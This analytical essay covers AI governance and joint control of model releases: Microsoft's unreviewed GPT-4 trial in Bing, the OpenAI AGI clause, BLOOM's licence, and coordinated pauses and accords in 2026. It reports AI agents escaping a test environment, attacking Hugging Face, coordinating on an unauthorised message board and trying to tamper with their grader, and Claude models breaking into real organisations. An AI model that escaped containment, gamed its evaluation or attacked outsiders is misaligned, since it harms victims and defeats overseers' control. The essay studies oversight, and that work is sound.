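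Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first denied this, saying that the India tests hadn't used any OpenAI models and that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. Microsoft reversed itself after the article came out, when Shaw said that the company had done more research and found a "small flight" (a limited trial) in which Bing mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. The joint board hadn't reviewed the trial beforehand but had approved it later.

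Microsoft admits that the test took place without the review. Its statements to Roose don't establish how the board found out or whether it tried to stop the wider launch. The evidence on those points is Kokotajlo's account. Rosie Campbell, another former OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she agreed that the deployment came before the board's review, but didn't think the model posed a huge risk.

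It is less clear whether GPT-4 caused the strange behaviour. gHacks' *Microsoft knew that AI would go crazy months ago* dates one user's complaint on Microsoft's support site to 23 November 2022. Fortune (2023) reports that when the user, in India, suggested sharing screenshots, the chatbot called it "a futile and desperate attempt". Bing's chatbot behaved similarly after its public launch the following February. But the complaint doesn't identify the model, and Microsoft told Semafor at the time that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models".

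If the complaint did come from the GPT-4 trial, the trial exposed a fault months before the public launch, as a small trial is meant to do. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, argued after that launch that such faults would be "impossible to discover in the lab". He may well have been right, but a safety board can't make much use of a complaint on a customer-support page if it doesn't know the trial is happening.

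OpenAI also seems to have had doubts about the public launch. Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI urged Microsoft to move slowly on adding GPT-4 to Bing, because reducing the inaccurate and strange answers might take time, but Microsoft went ahead. Shaw says the board's predecessor approved this launch, so any OpenAI representatives on that predecessor either accepted the launch despite the warning or had no power to refuse.

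About eighteen months passed between the user's complaint and Microsoft's admission, and during that time an outside observer could easily have concluded that nothing had happened. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Microsoft denied Kokotajlo's one specific complaint, a denial it later reversed, and warned that readers looking for dramatic allegations would be disappointed. Shaw's need for "more research" suggests that even Microsoft had no ready record of which model it had served to whom.

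### What OpenAI's directors heard

OpenAI's own board of directors was separate from the joint board, and it appears to have depended on Sam Altman, the chief executive, to learn what the joint board had decided. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that Altman didn't tell the directors about the India test. In the winter of 2022 he told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the joint board had approved only one.

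A later dispute concerned whether a model needed the joint board's approval at all. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified under oath for the Musk trial that Altman had incorrectly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the board. According to a report on the website Sarkariforms, Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4, and also mentioned a false statement about the legal department. The two women were probably describing the same episode.

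Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, Piedmont Exedra reports, but this is one side's argument in a lawsuit. The sworn testimony is fairly good evidence that Altman claimed an exemption the lawyers hadn't given, though McCauley may have heard of it from Murati and had her own quarrel with him. It is weaker evidence that the model never had a review.

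TechCrunch lists the India test among the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and the company overhauled its board, adding new members. The known consequences of the test therefore affected OpenAI's leadership rather than Microsoft, which had run the test and got approval afterwards.

### When a member can skip the vote

Both episodes turned on whether a launch reached the joint board at all, which one company could apparently decide for itself. The voting rule makes little difference to a launch that never comes to a vote. In the earlier example of five members, each of whom wrongly approves a dangerous release 10% of the time, unanimity let only 0.001% of dangerous releases through. Now suppose that one launch in twenty skips the vote and goes out on a single member's judgement:

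0.95 × 0.001% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.5%

With these bypasses, unanimity would let through about 500 times as many dangerous releases as it would without them. It would still be safer than majority voting, which would let through about 1.3%, but reducing the number of bypasses would help far more than adding another required vote.

A consortium could treat every trial on outside users, however small, as a deployment unless the joint board exempts it in writing. It could also send the board's decisions directly to each member's directors, so that no executive has to relay them. Neither rule would have revealed the India test if the team running it had forgotten to ask for approval or had chosen not to.

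To enforce joint approval, the other members need to see what the machines are doing. A board that doesn't control the servers hears about a launch from the member that does, from users, or from someone who has resigned. OpenAI could have asked for a log, readable by its own staff, of every model that Microsoft served to the public. But a log would reveal a breach only after it had begun. To prevent one, the members would need locks like the split keys and signed chip rules described earlier, and Microsoft would have had to accept them on its own data centres.

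Campbell's view that the model wasn't very dangerous is the best defence of what happened, and later approval is consistent with it. But approval after the fact is worth much less for a model that can break into other companies' systems.

### Who decides that AGI has arrived

The partnership contract also made some of each company's rights depend on the arrival of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this idea to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license only "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. Willison cites a report by The Information that a 2023 agreement instead tied AGI to whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its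 early investors.

Under the contract that OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, OpenAI would still declare when it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), but an independent expert panel had to verify the declaration. Until then, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI therefore needed the panel's agreement to end these arrangements by declaring AGI, and Microsoft couldn't block the declaration on its own if the panel agreed with OpenAI.

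However, the panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration. If OpenAI made none, or the experts took a year to decide, the existing terms, most of which favoured Microsoft, stayed in force. The announcement didn't specify who would choose the experts, how many had to agree, or how long they could take.

The panel also had no announced power over safety. Its verdict would not have stopped a training run or a deployment, and some restraints would have loosened when AGI arrived. Microsoft, for example, gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so, its models were subject to limits on computing power until OpenAI declared AGI. These limits were well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of 2025. Microsoft could also use OpenAI's post-AGI models, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement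 didn't define. An AI consortium would want such a milestone to trigger stricter rules instead.

OpenAI also regained some freedom. It could develop products with other companies, and Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, though OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI could also release the weights of models that met certain capability criteria. This condition is closer to a shared rule on release than the AGI panel is, but the companies didn't publish the criteria or say who would apply them.

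The October terms lasted six months. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a deal over cloud computing, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft made noises about disputing that deal but didn't go to court. On 27 April 2026 the two partners changed their contract again, on terms that Microsoft (2026) published the same day:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
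| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI may sell access for other companies' software | Azure until AGI, except to US national security customers | Any cloud, but Azure normally comes first |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, with a cap, regardless of technical progress |
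| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Computing limits on Microsoft's own AGI work | Apply if it uses OpenAI's technology before AGI is declared | Not mentioned |

Willison and Directions on Microsoft read the new wording on payments as the end of the AGI clause. They are probably right, since the exclusive licence and the open-ended payments were the main terms the panel's verdict would have changed. But Microsoft's announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. As late as February 2026, the companies jointly stated that the AGI definition and process were unchanged, so the panel may still have a role in the research rights.

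The October and April announcements don't mention the Deployment Safety Board either. If the board still reviews models, its position is weaker now because OpenAI can sell through clouds neither member owns. Amazon would have to promise separately not to run models the board hadn't approved.

The contract also shows that two partners can change a joint rule quickly when both gain from the change. Both companies had something to trade in April, but two governments that disagree about a dangerous training run may have nothing comparable to offer each other.

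### BLOOM: one decision, then no control

BigScience, a research collaboration from 2021 to 2022, divided control very differently. More than a thousand researchers took part, most of them volunteers. The AI company Hugging Face coordinated the work, and French public bodies provided time on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris. In July 2022 the collaboration published the weights of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that could write in 46 human languages.

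The participants had intended from early on to make BLOOM widely available, so they argued mainly about the terms. They wrote an ethical charter together, and a working group on law and ethics drafted a licence that drew on it. The licence was a compromise between an ordinary open-source licence, which would have let people use BLOOM for anything, and keeping the weights private, which would have defeated the purpose of the project. Anyone can download and modify the model for free if they accept thirteen restrictions on its use, which forbid, for instance, using it to give medical advice or to help decide asylum cases. Anyone who passes on a modified version must pass on the restrictions as well.

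The licence includes a right to restrict misuse of the model remotely and a request that users make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The right has little practical value because BLOOM has no off-switch and its users need no further permission to run it. The thousand participants therefore lost almost all their power over the model when they published it. A copyright or contract claim remained possible, but BigScience was never a legal entity, so it was unclear who would bring one.

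Promising in advance to release the model openly was tolerable for BLOOM, which was useful for research but not very capable even by the standards of 2022. OpenEuroLLM, a group of about twenty European universities, companies and computing centres that began work in 2025, has also promised to make its models open. This settles the release decision before anyone has seen the model. If a late test showed a dangerous ability, members who wanted to hold back the weights would have to persuade the rest, before the first download, to break a public commitment.

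## Rival AI companies in 2026: stopping alone and agreeing to slow down together

OpenAI and Microsoft were supposed to approve a shared model together, whereas rivals with separate models can each stop without asking anyone. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their own work after their AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. In the autumn, they and their competitors tried to agree to slow down together. The same incidents prompted both efforts, so they allow a rough comparison of how fast one company can act alone and how fast several can act together.

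### Stopping alone

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym. About 95% of them ran an unreleased research model. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face's systems. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the system grading them.

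The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI announced the two-week pause in training on 18 August, 29 days after that discovery. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

The September pause was much faster. After a research model reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the run, extended the pause to other work on its most capable models, and resumed training eleven days later.

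Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, it reported that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations.

Much of the delay in these cases came before anyone had a decision to make. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended, four days after the victim went public. At least three months passed between Anthropic's first breach and its disclosure. A common channel for reporting attacks might help companies learn sooner what their own systems had done, which would save more time than a faster vote.

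Deciding alone also meant that each company judged for itself whether its fixes were adequate. OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it confirmed that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It had set stricter safety requirements before the restart, and these may well have been enough, but nobody outside the company had to agree that they were.

These pauses are also weak evidence that a company would stop because of an early warning. Both companies acted after their own systems had attacked outsiders, when continuing as before would have been hard to defend to customers or a court. A test score that suggests danger puts much less pressure on a company, and a bad result from a competitor's model puts even less.

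### Promises to pause that depend on competitors

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that Anthropic would now hold back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on regular Risk Reports.

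Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. This concern is reasonable, but a promise to pause only while holding a significant lead requires little. At most one company can have a significant lead over all the others, so if every developer adopted this policy, at most one would have to pause, and in a close race none would. Pausing would also use up the lead. For example, a company that is six months ahead and regards a lead under three months as insignificant could resume after three months if its rivals kept working at the same speed, even if it had not fixed the problem.

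OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, contains a different condition. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote when it announced the framework, "we may adjust our requirements." It would first have to confirm that this had happened and conclude that lower safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. (Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so this clause may not last.)

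Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, is vaguer. It describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good if only one company applies them. Google's adoption of these safeguards "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols."

Anthropic's clause covers whether to pause at all, OpenAI's covers how far it may lower its safeguards after a rival has acted, and Google's covers whether to adopt certain safeguards. But each company decides for itself whether its clause's condition holds, and it may not know much about its rivals' unreleased models. A company that wrongly believes a competitor is close behind will think its lead is too small to let it slow down.

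These policies put into writing the problem from the earlier race model, in which each company does best to stop only if the other one stops. They include no mechanism for getting everyone to stop together. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause in 2026 without waiting for competitors, so the policies' conditions don't fully predict behaviour. But an eleven-day pause has little effect on a company's position in the race, and nobody knows whether either company would stop for six months while the others carried on.

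### From a letter to a standards body

Employees raised the problem publicly before their chief executives did. In July 2026, senior staff at several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the signatories called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The statement bound nobody because the signatories couldn't commit their employers.

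On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued for acting now because companies had begun to use AI to build better AI, which shortened the time between model generations, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown that existing safeguards were inadequate. Financial Express quotes him as worrying that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

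Amodei did not call for a halt to training. He proposed to slow the growth of capabilities in three steps:

1. Each company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety procedures, report incidents as they happened and assess its models independently. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks.
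2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on development.
3. Governments, including undemocratic ones, would coordinate worldwide, with inspections to verify that everyone complied.

The first step needs no agreement between competitors, and Anthropic adopted it immediately. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised that same day to do so too. The step adds people who can raise an alarm but gives them no power to stop a run, so a company could listen to its evaluators and still continue the run.

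The second step comes closest to the pre-agreed trigger in the earlier models of delay. Holland & Knight's example is a checkpoint for hacking. If a model could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to obtain specified safety certifications before training it further or deploying it. Companies could also agree to limit the computing power they used, the kinds of training they ran, or the use of AI to improve AI. They would still have to decide who ran the test and who could change the threshold.

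Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, endorsed the essay on the day it appeared, and Huamani lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter too. But they were endorsing a general proposal, which didn't require any of them to accept a particular limit on a particular model.

In July, Hassabis had already called for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* made public the body's tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

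According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the planned authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

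The model for the plan was FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and most brokers who deal with the public must by law belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, has to approve most changes to FINRA's rules. The AI companies' version had no government agency above it, and the companies hadn't decided what enforcement powers it would have. The three founders also hadn't announced a voting rule, so it was unclear whether one of them could block a stricter standard.

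Smaller companies might not trust the plan under any voting rule. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needed guardrails but objected to letting the largest companies write them. A $10 million test, for example, would be trivial for Google but could keep a small competitor out of the market.

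### Two signed texts

The White House accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", came 17 days after Amodei's essay. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of it. Each company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely", so Google, for instance, gets no vote on what Meta trains. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the arrangement as self-regulation.

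Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord's controls add to any other precautions a company takes, so a signatory may be stricter than the accord requires. The companies are to meet regularly to update the standards but have announced no voting rule, and a company that disliked a new standard could presumably ignore it.

The accord might gain some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers, so a company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord would risk FTC action. Crowell & Moring also points to new state laws, including one in Illinois that requires safety audits. The signatories accepted that it might make sense "over time" to turn their commitments into law. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomes the voluntary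 approach in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* but thinks it leaves important questions unanswered.

The companies and the administration set the first deadlines 65 days later, at the meeting on 3 December. CNA reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their outside auditors by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aimed to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

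The Paris declaration of 9 November deals more directly with stopping. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, France, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. BetaKit, a Canadian technology site, counted six governments and ten companies. The developers promised "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control" during training, during internal use and after deployment.

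The declaration commits signatories to having a switch, but it specifies no test result or incident that would oblige a company to use it, and no signatory can order another to do so. The words "within their control" also exclude copies that outsiders run from published weights, and several signatories, such as Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, publish their weights.

The declaration could still speed up a response by spreading information. Governments and companies committed to set up early warning systems, share information about serious incidents, and publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Most of this remained to be built. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help, and they left the common evaluation framework to later work.

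The developers agreed to comply with safety standards that their national authorities set or recognise. A government can therefore tighten the rules for its own companies without asking the other signatories. When BetaKit reported on the declaration, the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed it, but it remained open to new signatories.

Critics focused on enforcement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a legal scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the statement but expected it to fail unless regulators followed it up.

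| | Who can change it | Does it bind companies? | May a company be stricter? | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July statement | Nobody, since it was a request to governments | No | Yes | Evidence in an antitrust suit |
| Amodei's three steps | Each company for the first, several companies or governments for the others | Only through a company's own pledge | Yes | Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged the first step |
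| Standards Authority | Its founders, with no voting rule announced | Not settled | Presumably | Planned for launch by early 2027 |
| White House accord | The six companies at their regular meetings | No | Yes | First deadlines on 31 December and 31 January |
| Paris declaration | Its signatories, while national authorities set their own standards | No | Yes | Signed, with the common framework still to come |

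On 4 December, executives from several of the same companies attended a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles for AI. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles would have developers share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but aren't meant to shape future regulation. Britain also planned to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to assemble a coalition of countries willing to regulate AI.

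### Why an agreed slowdown may be illegal

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They asked to represent all paying subscribers in the US. They claim the companies agreed to slow down and that customers would get less for their money as a result.

The plaintiffs accept that any of these companies may slow down on its own for safety. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. They object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down, which they call a "shortcut". OpenAI's pauses in August and September would therefore be lawful by the plaintiffs' own account, but they claim that a promise by all four companies to pause for the same two weeks would be unlawful.

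To win, the plaintiffs must prove that the companies made an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough if each might have chosen it independently. The plaintiffs rely on the July statement, Amodei's essay and the endorsements that followed within hours. The companies can answer that agreeing with an opinion in public is different from promising to act on it. Altman's most definite promise was to admit outside evaluators, which doesn't limit what OpenAI can build.

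Public statements can still expose companies to antitrust action. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, used a public call with investors to set out the terms on which his company would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled the case in 2006. A chief executive who announced "we will pause for three months if the other three do" would be making the kind of conditional commitment that helps in the race model, but a regulator might see it as the same sort of invitation.

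The companies did not immediately comment to the Associated Press when the suit was filed. Before the suit, Amodei had written that the government should mediate or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which a plaintiff could cite as evidence that he knew of the legal problem, but Altman had written that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start reassuring people. The judge refused SpaceXAI's request to separate its part of the case from the others, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The ruling doesn't settle whether anyone broke the law.

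If the plaintiffs can prove an agreement, its legality will depend heavily on its form. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and plain limits on output, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight thinks a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output, in which case even a compelling safety argument would probably not make it legal. The firm contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with an agreement to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable, which looks much easier to defend in court.

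In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price because it believed that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this safety defence in 1978, ruling that the engineers couldn't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agree to slow down because competition makes them careless would be making a very similar argument.

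This is a problem for the minimum rules that consortium designers tend to prefer. When a rule governs the speed of development, a minimum level of caution is also a maximum speed. A company that promises to wait at least three months between models can wait six but not two, and an antitrust plaintiff will attack the part of the rule that stops the company from moving faster.

Existing antitrust exemptions cover only some of what the companies might agree to do. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government in time, the Act also limits a successful plaintiff to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. However, its definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict the partners' other research. The Act could protect companies that build a common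 test for hacking ability, but probably not an agreement that they would all stop training when a model scored too high.

The same Act partly protects organisations that write technical standards, provided they follow open and balanced procedures. It doesn't protect the companies that take part, so it could help the Standards Authority more than its founders. FINRA has stronger legal protection because a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies made their plan easier to launch by giving up federal oversight, but they lost the feature that makes it easiest for competitors to regulate each other.

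Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement. In March 2020 the department and the FTC promised to answer requests about urgent pandemic work within seven days of receiving the information they needed. The same turnaround would be fast enough for many AI emergencies, but a favourable answer doesn't stop private customers from suing. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence in court for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises, and the administration used it in August 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate. It might in principle cover an AI pause that served national defence.

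Both routes depend on the government's cooperation. Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Crowell & Moring warns that even the regular meetings under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns. The standards discussed at those meetings so far concern internal controls and audits, which are easier to defend than a common limit on the pace of development. The legal risk may be one reason neither signed text sets a pace, though the companies also had commercial reasons to leave it out.

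### A joint pause prepared in advance

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) described a more concrete arrangement. Developers would first test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work on it and notify the others, who would pause related work. The developers would then study the danger, add safeguards, and resume only once their models met agreed safety thresholds.

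OpenAI did most of this by itself in the summer of 2026, but its competitors were under no obligation to act. Such an obligation would have been useful because Claude models had been breaking into real organisations during tests since April, so a failure at one company was a good reason to check the others. A notice on 20 July could at least have required every developer to inspect its cyber tests before continuing them.

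Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to get developers to take part. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, hire the same auditor and pause when it reported a failure, or obey a law. Alaga and Schuett recognised antitrust law as an obstacle. The 2026 pauses resemble the voluntary version, except that each company stopped only its own work. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor instead of sharing one, so if an auditor found a dangerous ability at OpenAI, another firm's auditor might never hear of it.

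The dates show how far the joint efforts had got by comparison:

| Date | Step | Days after OpenAI's discovery on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause | 29 |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned run | 39 |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports its own pauses | 42 |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay and rivals endorse it | 54 |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training again | 62 |
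| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | 71 |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes | 73 |
| 9 November | Governments and companies sign the Paris declaration | 112 |
| 3 December | Accord signatories set their first deadlines | 136 |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards are due | 195 |

OpenAI had stopped and restarted twice before the accord's signatories set a deadline for hiring auditors. If all goes to plan, the first minimum standards will arrive about six weeks before the earliest date when Amodei feared a swarm could take over the internet.

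OpenAI's managers already had the authority to stop their own machines. The joint efforts had to start by finding out who would take part, then write a text and work out whether it was legal, all while the companies were still dealing with the incidents. A consortium could do this work beforehand, so the difference between 11 days and 195 days does not show how much delay comes from needing consent.

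The joint steps also came quickly because the companies agreed only on the easy parts. Six competitors and a president reached agreement in seventeen days, which is fast, but their single page set no common limit on training. Agreeing on when Google must stop its most valuable project would have taken much longer, and Google might have refused to sign.

A company acting alone can stop a dangerous run within hours, but its rivals keep training, so it has reason to keep the pause short. A pacing agreement could remove some of that pressure, but no company had accepted a common pace by early December 2026. The case for preparing a joint pause in advance is therefore fairly strong, at least for dangers that several companies' models are likely to share. If a run has already gone wrong, the company operating the machines should be free to stop it at once without consulting anyone.
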